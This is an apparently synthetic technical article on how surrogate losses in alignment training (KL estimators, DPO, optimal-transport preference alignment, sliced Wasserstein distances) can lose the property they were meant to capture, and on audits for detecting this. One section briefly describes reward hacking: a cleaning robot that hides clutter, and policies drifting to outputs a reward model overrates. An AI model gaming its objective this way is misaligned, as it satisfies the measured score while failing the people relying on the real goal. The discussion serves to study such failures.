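# Surrogate losses in AI alignment that lose the property they were built to capture, and how to detect it

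## What a surrogate loss is and how it can lose its purpose

A surrogate loss is a quantity that a machine-learning method minimizes in place of the one its designers care about, usually because the latter takes too much computation or provides no useful gradient for training. Surrogates are common in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Developers use them to train language models on human preferences, to keep a model close to one they trust, and to preserve the structure of a model's internal representations. Surrogates often work well, but sometimes a surrogate no longer depends on the property that made the method attractive. The loss then falls during training while that property drifts because nothing constrains it.

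Four points in the plane are enough to produce such a case. Suppose a method should make one set of points resemble another, including how the two coordinates vary together, but compares only the projections on the two axes to save computation. Let set A be {(1,1), (−1,−1)} and set B be {(1,−1), (−1,1)}. Both sets project to 1 and −1 on each axis, so the loss between them is zero. Yet the correlation between the coordinates is +1 in A and −1 in B, the largest possible difference. Comparing the sets in the plane itself would give a distance of 2, because every point of A lies at distance 2 from every point of B. Projecting on the diagonal y = x would also reveal the difference, because A lands on √2 and −√2 while both points of B land on 0.

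The target objective is the quantity that researchers say their method optimizes, before any approximation. In the example, it is the distance between the two sets in the plane. The surrogate loss is the easier-to-compute quantity that the training code minimizes instead, here the mismatch between axis projections. The motivating property is the feature of the target objective that the researchers give as the reason for the method, here its sensitivity to correlation.

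### Why methods replace their targets

Some targets contain a sum that is too large to compute. Training a language model often involves measuring how far it has moved from its starting point, and the exact answer is a sum over every response the model could give. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) gives this combinatorial growth as the reason practical algorithms estimate the quantity from sampled responses. The simplest estimate can be negative even though the true quantity never is, as *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) points out.

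Other targets, such as a count of mistakes, are easy to compute but useless for gradient descent, which trains neural networks by following the slope of a loss. A very small change in the model's parameters nearly always leaves the count the same, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, and where the count does change, it jumps. Searching without slopes is also hard. Even for linear classifiers, finding the one with the fewest errors is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. *Supervised Classification* (2017) sets out the usual remedy, which is to minimize a convex (bowl-shaped) function that bounds the error count from above, such as the hinge loss or a suitably scaled logistic loss. Mohri and Zhong (2026) describe preference learning in the same terms in *Mind the Gap*. The target is the share of response pairs that a model puts in the wrong order, and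 the surrogate is a smoother function of the difference between the two responses' scores.

Matching problems give another reason to use surrogates. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance compares two sets of points that lie in different spaces, such as the representations inside two networks of different width. Computing it requires finding the matching under which distances within one set agree best with distances within the other. Many papers had called this NP-hard before *Graph Distortion Distances, Gromov–Hausdorff and the Hardness of Gromov–Wasserstein* (Breitung, Gervens and Pörzgen, 2026) gave the first formal proof. *A Note on the NP-Hardness on Quadratic Optimization over Doubly Stochastic Matrices* (Soh, 2026) gives a shorter proof for the squared-error version by rewriting a known hard problem, finding a closed tour that visits every vertex of a graph once, as a Gromov–Wasserstein problem.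 According to Soh, the fast algorithms in common use reach only local or approximate solutions; slower ones based on semidefinite programming often find the true optimum and certify it. This hardness is a good reason to use a surrogate, but it doesn't show that any particular surrogate can be trusted.

### Preferences, rewards and the KL penalty

Much alignment training starts from preference pairs: a prompt x, two responses to it, and a verdict on which is better. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a reward r(x, y), one number for each response y, lies behind these verdicts:

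P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time. This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward to such data and then trains the policy, which is the language model seen as a distribution π(y|x) over responses, to earn a high reward without moving far from a fixed reference policy π_ref. The reference is normally the model as it stood before this stage. The objective is to maximize

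E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the reverse KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that are improbable under the reference. Swapping the arguments gives the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference's responses and generally has a different value. The KL term is meant to keep the policy close to the reference, and the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, justify the penalty on the grounds that the reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and that without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

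This objective has a known optimal policy:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and computing it again takes a sum over all responses. Solved for the reward, the formula becomes

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

Every policy therefore has an implicit reward, the reward for which it would be optimal. This reward equals β times the log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with rewards 1 and 0, the reference gives each a probability of one half, and β = 1. Then Z is about 1.86, and the optimal policy gives the better response 73% of the time. (At β = 0.1 it would do so more than 99.99% of the time, and at β = 10 only 52.5%.) The two log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62, and adding log Z, which is 0.62, to each recovers the rewards 1 and 0. The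 term log Z(x) cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt, so Rafailov and colleagues could use this formula to develop direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model.

### Transport on a line

The Wasserstein distance measures the least movement needed to turn one set of points into another. For two sets of n equally weighted points, each way of pairing them off gives an average of the p-th power of the distances within the pairs. The Wasserstein distance is the p-th root of the smallest such average. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (Nguyen, 2025) reports that, in general, the standard exact method needs on the order of n³ log n steps.

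For two equal-sized sets of points on a line, sorting both sets and pairing them in order minimizes the total squared distance. For example, {5, 0, 2} and {3, 9, 1} sort to 0, 2, 5 and 1, 3, 9. Pairing these in order gives a total of 1 + 1 + 16 = 18, or 6 on average, and each of the other five pairings gives at least 26. Sorting works because removing a crossing reduces the total. If 0 is paired with 3 and 2 with 1, the pairs cross and their squared distances sum to 10; swapping the partners reduces the sum to 2. Nguyen proves the general result by repeating such swaps until no crossing remains, which works for any cost function that is strictly convex in the difference between the points.

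Sorting takes on the order of n log n steps, which reduces the number of steps by a factor of roughly a million for a thousand points. Sliced distances extend this speedup to high dimensions by averaging one-dimensional distances over many projections.

### Four ways a replacement can fail

A surrogate may give equal scores to things that differ in the property it was meant to capture, as the axis projections do with pairs A and B. If a model should reproduce A but currently produces B, its loss and gradient are both zero, so neither more data nor longer training will change it. Such a tie is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the target either. For example, the Bradley–Terry likelihood is the same for two rewards that differ by an amount depending only on the prompt, but Rafailov and colleagues show that two such rewards also have the same optimal policy under the KL-regularized objective.

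In other cases the surrogate responds to the property but has its minimum at a different point than the target does. Suppose the target is the average absolute error of a single guess for the numbers 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, but the code minimizes squared error because it is smoother. The best guess for the target is the median, 0, which has an average absolute error of 2. Minimizing squared error exactly gives the mean, 2, which has an average absolute error of 3.2.

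Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found this fault in methods for estimating how well a model will perform on unfamiliar data. These methods train a second model, the critic, to agree with the first on the original data and disagree with it on the new data. Because a count of disagreements is hard to optimize directly, researchers had replaced it with smooth losses. Marchant and colleagues proved that the best critic under the existing surrogates can differ from the best critic under the count. The surrogates therefore lack consistency, the guarantee that optimizing the surrogate loss also optimizes the target error. They also proposed a consistent surrogate, and critics trained with it reached a larger discrepancy than those trained with the earlier losses in almost 80% of the scenarios tested. A larger discrepancy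 is more accurate because the methods aim to find the largest one any critic can achieve.

In a related result for preference losses, Mohri and Zhong prove that a model's loss can come arbitrarily close to the lowest available while the model still ranks a pair wrongly. In their construction, the exact minimum does correspond to the right order, but a nearly minimal loss doesn't guarantee few errors. Practitioners depend on that guarantee because training rarely ends at an exact minimum.

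A surrogate can also have the right value but the wrong gradient. For example, if a policy chooses between two responses with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference gives each a probability of one half, the reverse KL is about 0.19 and its slope with respect to the first probability is log 4, about 1.39. The simplest estimator, called K1 in the literature, is the log-ratio of a sampled response, and its average equals the reverse KL exactly. Standard software differentiates this estimator with the sample held fixed. The first response then contributes a slope of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and the second −1/0.2 = −5. Their weighted average, 0.8 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 5, is zero, so on average the penalty does not push the policy toward the reference.

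Shah and colleagues derive the same zero for full language models. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) attributes it to a missing term. Changing the policy also changes how often each response is sampled, and a calculation that treats the sample as fixed leaves this out. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) notes the opposite combination in K2, half the squared log-ratio, which has an incorrect value but the correct reverse-KL gradient. In the two-response example, K2 averages 0.17 where the true value is 0.19, and its average slope is 1.39. Someone who checked only values would keep K1 and reject K2, even though only K2 gives the correct gradient as a term in the loss.

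Lastly, a replacement may be provably exact, but only under an assumption that the application does not meet. For example, matching two sets of points on a line in sorted order minimizes the total loss if the loss is an increasing, convex function of distance. The square root of distance is not convex, so sorting can give the wrong matching. To move {0, 1} onto {1, 2}, sorting moves each point by 1, for a total loss of 2. Leaving the point at 1 in place and moving 0 to 2 gives a total loss of only about 1.41.

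DPO depends on an assumption of this kind. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025), its closed-form solution requires a policy that can represent every possible distribution over responses, but a real language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response. If no setting of the parameters reproduces the true reward, DPO settles on an approximation that depends on how often each comparison occurs in the data. Gopalan and colleagues construct a case in which DPO favours the second-best response over the best, even with unlimited data generated from the true reward. As with the mean and the median, the loss has its minimum in the wrong place, but finding the cause requires reading the conditions of the derivation.

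### When the target itself is wrong

Alignment researchers worry at least as much about objectives that were badly chosen to begin with. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a home-cleaning robot rewarded for minimizing visible clutter, which could lead it to hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. The fault would be in the specification, because the optimization would have worked as specified. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward misspecification as a proxy reward that does not preserve the true objective's ranking of outputs.

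To tell this apart from a surrogate fault, suppose a computer could optimize the stated target exactly, with no limits on time or compute. The robot would still hide the clutter, so its target is bad. But the points of pair B would move onto pair A and the correlation would become correct, so the fault in that case is in the surrogate.

Whether an error counts as a fault of the surrogate or of the target depends on what one takes as the target, and a single training pipeline can contain several targets. When RLHF fits its reward model, the target is correct ranking and the surrogate is the logistic loss. When it then trains the policy, the learned reward is part of the target objective, so any error in that reward counts as a fault of the target.

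The two faults can also make each other worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes how strong optimization pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where a high score no longer indicates quality. The KL penalty is meant to limit that movement. If the code puts K1 in the loss and differentiates it with the samples held fixed, the logged penalty has the correct average size, but on average it does not limit the policy's movement.

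## Writing out every step from the stated aim to the code

The easiest way to check a surrogate loss is to copy the sentence in which the researchers state their aim, then write under it each expression that replaces the one before, down to the line of code that computes the loss. The next step is to label each replacement and note the assumption it needs. None of this requires an experiment.

Each step can usually be labeled as an equality, a bound, an unbiased estimate, a limit, or a heuristic. An equality holds exactly under certain conditions, which belong on the same line. A bound needs a direction, because minimizing an upper bound limits how high the target can be, while minimizing a lower bound gives no such guarantee. An unbiased estimate is correct on average over random samples. A limit becomes correct as some quantity grows, such as the batch size, so it helps to write down the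 size used in the experiments. Any other replacement is a heuristic. Once the list is complete, if the last line whose value still depends on the motivating property comes before the code, the replacement just below that line removed the property.

### Alignment via Optimal Transport, line by line

Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues introduced a preference-training method called Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT) in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (2024). They argue that methods such as DPO compare responses one pair at a time, and that preferences within pairs do not imply a preference between whole distributions. Their stated aim is to make "the reward distribution of the positive samples stochastically dominant in the first order" over that of the negative samples. Positive samples are the responses annotators chose, and negative samples are the ones they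 rejected.

First-order stochastic dominance compares two distributions quantile by quantile. Let Q_U(t) be the value below which a share t of the distribution U lies, so that Q_U(0.5) is the median. U dominates V if Q_U(t) ≥ Q_V(t) for every t between 0 and 1. For two sets of equal size, we can check this by sorting both and comparing them rank by rank. The set {1, 3} dominates {0, 2} because 1 ≥ 0 and 3 ≥ 2. The set {0, 5} has a higher average than {1, 2} but doesn't dominate it, because 0 < 1.

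AOT has an unpaired version, for data in which chosen and rejected responses may answer different prompts, and a paired version. In the unpaired version, uᵢ is the log-ratio of the i-th chosen response and vᵢ that of the i-th rejected response:

uᵢ = log(π(yᵢ⁺|xᵢ⁺) / π_ref(yᵢ⁺|xᵢ⁺)), vᵢ = log(π(yᵢ⁻|xᵢ⁻) / π_ref(yᵢ⁻|xᵢ⁻)).

The code sorts the two lists separately, subtracts them rank by rank and averages a penalty h over the differences:

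loss = (1/n) · Σ h(u₍ᵢ₎ − v₍ᵢ₎), usually with h(g) = log(1 + e^(−βg)).

The subscript in brackets means the i-th smallest value. The audit of this version looks as follows.

| Line | Expression | Label | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chosen rewards dominate rejected rewards | Stated aim | |
| 2 | Chosen log-ratios dominate rejected log-ratios | Heuristic | log Z(x) is the same for every prompt |
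| 3 | The share of quantiles that violate dominance is zero | Equality | |
| 4 | The average of h over all quantile gaps is small | Upper bound on line 3, after rescaling | h stays above a positive constant wherever the gap is negative |
| 5 | The cheapest matching of the two distributions under h has a small cost | Equality | h is convex |
| 6 | The sorted loss on a batch is small | Limit | The batch is large |
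| 7 | The gradient treats the sorted order as fixed | Equality for the batch, except at ties | |

The transport and sorting steps are sound, although they look like the most drastic simplification. Line 5 uses the previous section's theorem about points on a line, and the logistic penalty meets the theorem's convexity condition. Log-ratios are already one-dimensional, so AOT needs no projection. The gradient in line 7 is exact for the batch, but Melnyk and colleagues prove only that it becomes unbiased for the full distributions as the batch grows. Their hardware limited them to 35 samples per GPU. They also tried a smoothed sort, which lets gradients pass through the ordering itself, but it made little difference.

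Line 3 shows that the untrained model already meets the aim. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so every log-ratio is 0, the two distributions coincide, and dominance holds because the definition requires only "at least as large". DPO's pairwise condition, written as an inequality between log-ratios, has the same trivial solution. The logistic penalty still trains the model because it keeps falling as a positive gap widens, which goes beyond what the aim requires.

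Melnyk and colleagues show that, if some available policy achieves dominance, the expected violation, measured by the squared hinge max(0, −g)², shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The reference policy has zero violation under that penalty for every n, so this convergence guarantee does not require any improvement over it. Their appendix describes a related failure, in which a policy trained on the squared hinge ends with small violations and no quantile better than the baseline. They fix it by adding a positive margin to the penalty.

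### What sorting discards

The table does not include the pairing of responses by prompt. Melnyk and colleagues derive line 2 by recasting DPO's condition, that the chosen response has the higher log-ratio on every prompt, as a condition on two distributions. If the data are paired, this step drops the pairing, and the sort only implements the recast condition.

Suppose the chosen responses to two prompts have log-ratios 1 and 3. In case A the rejected responses have log-ratios 0 and 2, so the policy ranks the chosen response higher on both prompts. In case B the rejected responses have log-ratios 2 and 0, so the policy ranks the rejected response higher on the first prompt.

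| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen log-ratios | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Rejected log-ratios | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 50% |
| DPO loss, β = 1 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Sorted loss, β = 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

After sorting, both cases have gaps of 1 and 1. DPO uses the original gaps. In case B, these are −1 and 3, which give losses of 1.31 and 0.05.

With more prompts, the result can be worse. If the chosen log-ratios are 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and the rejected log-ratios are 2, 4, 6, 8, 0, both in prompt order, every sorted gap is still 1 and dominance is perfect, but the policy ranks only the last pair correctly. The same pattern works at any size, so a batch of 35 pairs can have perfect dominance and an accuracy below 3%. Accuracy can't fall to zero if the gaps are positive, because the chosen responses then have a higher average log-ratio, so at least one must score above the rejected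 response it is paired with.

Dominance is therefore a weaker condition than the one it replaced. Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*, use an equivalent definition: U dominates V if they can be matched so that U is never the smaller. DPO's condition requires this of one particular matching, the one in the data, so if every pair is in the right order, dominance follows. The claim that pairwise methods do not imply distributional preference is thus true only of models that still get some pairs wrong (as real ones do). *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a similar one-way implication, that dominance for each prompt separately implies dominance when the prompts are pooled. Case B shows that the converse fails.

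Sorting finds the matching with the lowest loss, so the sorted logistic loss can never exceed the DPO loss on the same paired batch with the same β. Because it is only a lower bound on the DPO loss, making it small guarantees nothing about the original pairs.

In case B, DPO's gradient is about 15 times larger on the misordered pair than on the correct one, while the sorted loss's gradient is equally large on all four responses. The sorted loss still raises both chosen responses and lowers both rejected ones, because sorting keeps the labels and discards only which chosen response was paired with which rejected one. With a squared hinge of margin 1, max(0, 1 − g)², both sorted gaps equal the margin, so the loss and gradient are zero and the first prompt's pair stays misordered.

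How much the sort discards also depends on two settings. The first is batch size. A batch with a single pair has nothing to reorder, so AOT on paired data is identical to DPO. In case B, batches of one give an average loss of 0.68 and a batch of two gives 0.31. Melnyk and colleagues found that scores on a chat benchmark rose with batch size, and attribute this to a better approximation of dominance. But larger batches also reduce gradient noise, so the trend alone doesn't establish the cause.

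The other setting is β. A small β keeps the scaled gaps in a small range, where the logistic penalty is nearly linear, and the average of a linear function of the gaps is the same for every matching. At β = 0.01, the paper's default, the sorted and DPO losses in case B are 0.68816 and 0.68821. If all the log-ratios were 100 times larger, the difference would be as large as it is at β = 1. Such values are realistic late in training, since a log-ratio is a sum over all the tokens of a response, and the paper plots its reward quantiles on an axis from 0 to −1000.

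### The paired version

For paired data, Melnyk and colleagues first subtract within each prompt and then compare the policy with the reference:

uᵢ = log(π(yᵢ⁺|xᵢ) / π(yᵢ⁻|xᵢ)), vᵢ = log(π_ref(yᵢ⁺|xᵢ) / π_ref(yᵢ⁻|xᵢ)).

Each number is a margin, the amount by which a model favours the chosen response over the rejected one. The aim is now for the policy's margins to dominate the reference's, and the code again sorts the two lists separately.

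This version still pairs the chosen and rejected responses to each prompt, but it no longer pairs the policy's margin on a prompt with the reference's margin on the same prompt. Suppose the policy has margins (3, 1) and the reference has (0, 2). Sorted, 1 ≥ 0 and 3 ≥ 2, so the policy dominates, although its margin on the second prompt is down from 2 to 1. The policy can even reverse a correct preference. Margins of (2, −2) dominate reference margins of (−3, 1), but on the second prompt the policy favours the rejected response and the reference favours the chosen one. DPO computes uᵢ − vᵢ for each prompt and would penalize the decline in both examples.

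### Comparing rewards across prompts

Line 2 of the audit replaced rewards with log-ratios, which leaves out the term β log Z(x). This term cancels when the loss compares responses to the same prompt, but the unpaired version compares responses to different prompts, so the term may not cancel.

Suppose β = 1 in case B, and log Z is 2 for the first prompt and 0 for the second. The chosen rewards are then 3 and 3, and the rejected rewards are 4 and 0. The highest rejected reward exceeds the highest chosen reward, so dominance fails for the rewards although it holds for the log-ratios. In case A, the chosen rewards are 3 and 3 and the rejected rewards are 2 and 2, so dominance still holds. It would hold for any other values of log Z, because each chosen response has a higher log-ratio than the rejected response to the same prompt, and adding the same number to both doesn't change which is higher.

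More data would not settle which values of log Z are right, because log Z shifts with a per-prompt constant that can't be determined from preferences. Whether chosen rewards dominate rejected rewards across prompts may therefore depend on how that constant is chosen. Melnyk and colleagues avoid a formal error by stating their definition in log-ratios, but by using the word "reward" in their aim, they promise more than the definition provides. The paired version doesn't have this problem, because log Z(x) cancels within each margin.

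### A squared penalty that limits the margin

AOT allows other penalties in line 4, including the least-squares penalty h(g) = (β − g)², in which β is a target margin. Melnyk and colleagues say openly that it is not a relaxation of the count of violations. They include it because IPO, a relative of DPO, uses a squared loss. Expanding the square shows what it does:

(β − g)² = β² − 2βg + g².

The middle term favours a large positive gap, while the last penalizes gaps of either sign. The minimum is at g = β, and beyond that point the penalty rises again. With β = 1, a quantile at which the chosen responses lead by 3 costs 4, the same as a quantile at which they trail by 1, and no lead at all costs only 1. Averaged over the sorted batch, the loss becomes

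β² − 2β · (mean of u − mean of v) + W₂²,

where W₂ is the Wasserstein distance with p = 2 between the two sets. The last term pulls the chosen and rejected distributions together. The minimum is a copy of the rejected distribution shifted up by β. That does satisfy dominance, but a policy with much stronger dominance would have a higher loss. A cap on the margin may be useful against overfitting, but it is a different aim from the one in line 1.

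Writing out the formulas also gives a reason to doubt one of the paper's comparisons. Melnyk and colleagues report that the logistic penalty performed better than the squared hinge and least squares, all with β = 0.01. But β has a different role in the logistic penalty than in the other two. In the logistic penalty, it multiplies the gap, so the loss keeps falling noticeably until the gap is in the hundreds. In the squared hinge, it is the margin, so the loss is zero once the gap reaches 0.01, and least squares penalizes any gap above 0.01. The logistic penalty may have performed better because of the value chosen for β rather than the penalty's shape.

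### Whether the lost pairing matters

The case for AOT is strongest on data that never contained pairs. Melnyk and colleagues trained on two such datasets, BeaverTails with over 300,000 samples and HelpSteer with about 35,000. Each prompt has one scored response, which they labeled chosen if its score was above the median and rejected if it was below. DPO can't use these data, and AOT's sorting doesn't discard any pairing because the data have none. They compared AOT with KTO, which also works without pairs. On BeaverTails, AOT scored 56.3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, against 43.5 for KTO and 42.0 for the model before training. On HelpSteer, AOT scored 45.6 and KTO 45.0. KTO was slightly ahead on grade-school mathematics on both datasets.

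One can also reply that the paper defines its goal as dominance over the whole distribution. By that definition, sorting solves the transport problem exactly. The objection applies only to someone who uses AOT in place of DPO on paired data and expects it to keep DPO's guarantee for each prompt.

Losing the pairing did no visible harm, even on paired data. The table shows results for Merlinite-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, after training on more than 60,000 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. The scores come from AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares Merlinite's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4's.

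| Method | GPT-4 as judge | Llama-3-70B as judge, mean of four runs |
|---|---|---|
| AOT, unpaired | 31.3 | 48.1 ± 0.35 |
| AOT, paired | 29.9 | 46.8 ± 1.48 |
| IPO | 27.7 | 45.7 ± 1.56 |
| DPO | 27.4 | 39.2 ± 2.35 |
| KTO | 24.9 | 33.8 ± 1.23 |
| Before training | 17.1 | 28.8 |

The unpaired version, which ignored the pairs it had, scored highest. It also beat the paired version on three of four other base models. On the remaining benchmarks, such as school science and mathematics, the methods were about equal. The advantage looks smaller against IPO, which keeps the pairing and came within 2.4 points of the best result in the repeated runs. DPO also keeps the pairing but trailed by almost 9 points, so whether a method keeps it evidently explains little of the variation here.

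But AlpacaEval measures the quality of new answers, and a model can write good answers while ranking many of the training pairs wrongly. Anyone who needs the ranking itself, for instance to use the implicit reward as a judge, has to measure it separately. Companies use AOT in their alignment work, according to Mroueh's *Industrial Applications of Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, and Hugging Face's training library, TRL, includes both versions of it. Measuring the ranking is easy in TRL because it logs two relevant metrics during training, which are described in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation. The first, the average reward margin, can't reveal wrongly ranked pairs, because an average of differences is the same under every matching. Before multiplication by β, it is 1 in case A, in case B and in the five-prompt example. The second, the reward accuracy,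 is the share of examples in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. It is 100% in case A, 50% in case B and 20% in the five-prompt example.

### Dominance over safety costs and over several metrics

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies dominance to safety. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, trains a cost model that scores how harmful a response is, then limits the policy's average cost. A policy with a low average cost can still cause rare but severe harms. To control this upper tail, Chittepu and colleagues want the policy's whole cost distribution to lie below the reference's.

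Their constraint adds up the quantile gaps in the desired direction and requires the total to reach a threshold κ:

∫ max(0, Q_ref(t) − Q_policy(t)) dt ≥ κ.

Quantiles at which the policy is worse than the reference contribute zero to the constraint's value instead of lowering it. Suppose the reference has costs 4 and 6 and the policy has costs 0 and 8. The gaps are 4 and −2, so the constraint's value is (4 + 0)/2 = 2. The policy satisfies the constraint with κ = 2, although its worst cost is 8 and the reference's is 6. An audit would therefore label the step from dominance to this constraint a heuristic. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a high value doesn't by itself certify dominance. Their guarantee of lower risk requires the violations in the other direction to vanish, which they say typically happens near convergence.

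The paper also offers weighted versions of the dominance constraint that emphasize the high-cost quantiles, and some of these did better than the unweighted constraint. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the cost model rated 93% of responses as safe for Safe RLHF, 92% for the unweighted constraint, and 97% for the version that weights only the most harmful tail. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, a judge model preferred the unweighted constraint in 38.0% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and preferred Safe RLHF in 39.8%. The margins of error are wide because there were only three random seeds, but these results show no clear benefit from the dominance constraint without extra weight on the tail.

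The evaluation needs checking too. Chittepu and colleagues report a "dominance difference", the violations in one direction minus those in the other. They point out that without weights this equals the difference in average cost. In the example it is 2 − 1 = 1, and the average cost falls from 5 to 4. The unweighted figure therefore can't show whether the tail improved, and improving the tail was the reason for replacing the average.

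A single reward or cost may also leave out too much. Rioux and colleagues extend dominance to several metrics. One model dominates another if some matching of their responses makes it at least as good on every metric. They criticize earlier methods for combining the metrics into one number, which ignores how the metrics vary together. They use the extension to rank finished models, and it involves its own replacements between the stated aim and the code. With n samples and d metrics, the error of the direct estimate shrinks only as n^(−1/d), so halving it with nine metrics takes about 512 times as much data. A smoothed transport problem avoids this slow rate, but it matches the original problem only as the smoothing goes to zero.

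In a test with 12 models and nine metrics, the resulting ranking agreed best with one based on ChatGPT's judgements. A simpler method that ignored the dependencies between metrics did almost as well, so ignoring them made little difference in this test. The extension would not restore the link between two responses to one prompt, which DPO relies on and AOT discards on paired data. It preserves the link between several scores of one response instead.

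## Testing what one-dimensional and sliced distances cannot tell apart

A written derivation shows where a property may have been lost, but not always how much of it remains. The second check, the paired-input test, is a small experiment that compares the surrogate loss on two inputs that differ in the property the loss was meant to capture and are otherwise as alike as possible. If the two values are equal, training on that loss can't favour either input.

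The second input often comes from a simple operation, such as shuffling a list, flipping the sign of a correlation or flattening a cloud of points into fewer dimensions. Losses computed from random samples are rarely exactly equal, so the test also needs several control inputs that all have the property. If the difference in loss within the pair is smaller than the spread among the controls, it is too small to be of much use in training.

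A stricter version uses gradient descent to find the second input, starting from one that lacks the property and lowering the loss as far as possible without restoring the property. Training also searches for whatever lowers the loss, so this version is closer to what will happen in practice.

### Averaging over directions

The sliced Wasserstein distance compares two clouds of n points in d dimensions through their projections on lines. For a direction θ, one projects every point on θ, sorts both sets of numbers and computes the one-dimensional distance W₂. Squaring this and averaging over all directions gives the squared sliced distance. No computer can try every direction, so in practice the code draws L of them at random:

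SW² ≈ (1/L) · Σ W₂²(projections on θₗ).

Computing the sliced-Wasserstein distance with n points, d dimensions and L slices takes on the order of Ldn steps for projecting and Ln log n for sorting, according to *Fast Approximation of the Sliced-Wasserstein Distance Using Concentration of Random Projections* (Nadjahi, Durmus and colleagues, 2021). With 1,000 points, 64 dimensions and 100 slices, that is about 7 million steps, compared with about 10 billion for the standard exact method in the full space.

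The point sets A and B from the opening example differ only in the sign of their correlation, which makes them a convenient test pair. On a slice at angle θ to the horizontal axis, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2|cos 2θ|. This is 0 on both axes and 2 on the diagonal, and its average over all angles is about 0.73. Averaging over all directions therefore detects the difference in correlation that the axis projections miss.

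By the Cramér–Wold theorem, any two distributions are identical if all their one-dimensional projections agree. The usual proof uses the characteristic function, which is the average of e^(i s·x) over the points x of a distribution. Its values at all vectors s together determine the distribution. Any vector s is a number t times some direction θ, so the value at s depends only on the projections on θ. If all projections of two distributions agree, their characteristic functions agree too, and the distributions are identical. The sliced distance is therefore a true distance when it includes every direction, because it is zero only between identical distributions.

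### How many slices are enough

The guarantee changes with finitely many slices. In *Reconstructing discrete measures from projections. Consequences on the empirical Sliced Wasserstein Distance*, Tanguy, Flamary and Delon (2023) study a distribution made of finitely many points in d dimensions, projected onto L random directions. Infinitely many other distributions have exactly the same projections if L ≤ d, but almost surely none do if L > d.

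The proof is easiest to picture in the plane. A slice gives each point's position along one direction, so the points must lie on a set of parallel lines perpendicular to that direction. A second slice gives another set of parallel lines, and the points must lie where the two sets cross. With n points there are n² crossings, and only n of them belong to the original distribution. For set A and the two axes, the crossings are the four points (±1, ±1). Set A occupies two of them and set B the other two, and any mixture of A and B has the same projections. A third random slice adds a third set of lines, which has zero probability of passing through a false crossing. In d dimensions, d slices leave n^d crossings and one more slice removes the false ones, however many points there are.

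An "almost surely" guarantee still allows highly symmetric exceptions. Tanguy and colleagues give the example of a regular hexagon, whose alternate corners form two triangles. These triangles have identical projections on three suitably chosen slices, even though the number of slices exceeds the dimension, which is two.

The theorem applies when the distributions are chosen after the slices. A single random slice almost surely distinguishes A from B, because their projections match only on the two axes. But if the training code reuses one fixed set of slices, gradient descent can converge to a distribution that matches the target on those slices but not on others. A paired-input test of such a loss should therefore use the slices from the training run and search for a second input that matches the first on them.

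Even with L > d, the theorem covers only a loss of exactly zero. Tanguy and colleagues acknowledge that a loss near zero may not show that the distributions are close. They also call it unsound to train with fewer than d slices, so large images would need more than a million. They add, however, that real images probably occupy far fewer dimensions than they have pixels.

Most training code draws new slices at every step, so the total soon exceeds d. *Properties of Discrete Sliced Wasserstein Losses* (Tanguy, Flamary and Delon, 2023) supports this practice. As the number of slices grows, the points where the gradient of the finite-slice loss is zero approach those of the full loss, and stochastic gradient descent converges towards such points. When the paper came out, nobody knew whether some of them are local minima that don't match the target.

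### Most slices look alike in high dimensions

More slices can't help if each of them contains very little information. A random slice of a high-dimensional cloud adds up many coordinates with random weights, and sums of many weakly related numbers tend to follow a Gaussian curve. A Gaussian on a line has only a mean and a variance, so most of the cloud's shape disappears. Nadjahi and colleagues turn this into a formula that needs no slices:

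SW² ≈ (1/d) · ‖m_U − m_V‖² + (1/d) · (√S_U − √S_V)².

Here m is the mean of a cloud of points and S is its total variance, the average squared distance of the points from m. The formula does not include correlations between coordinates.

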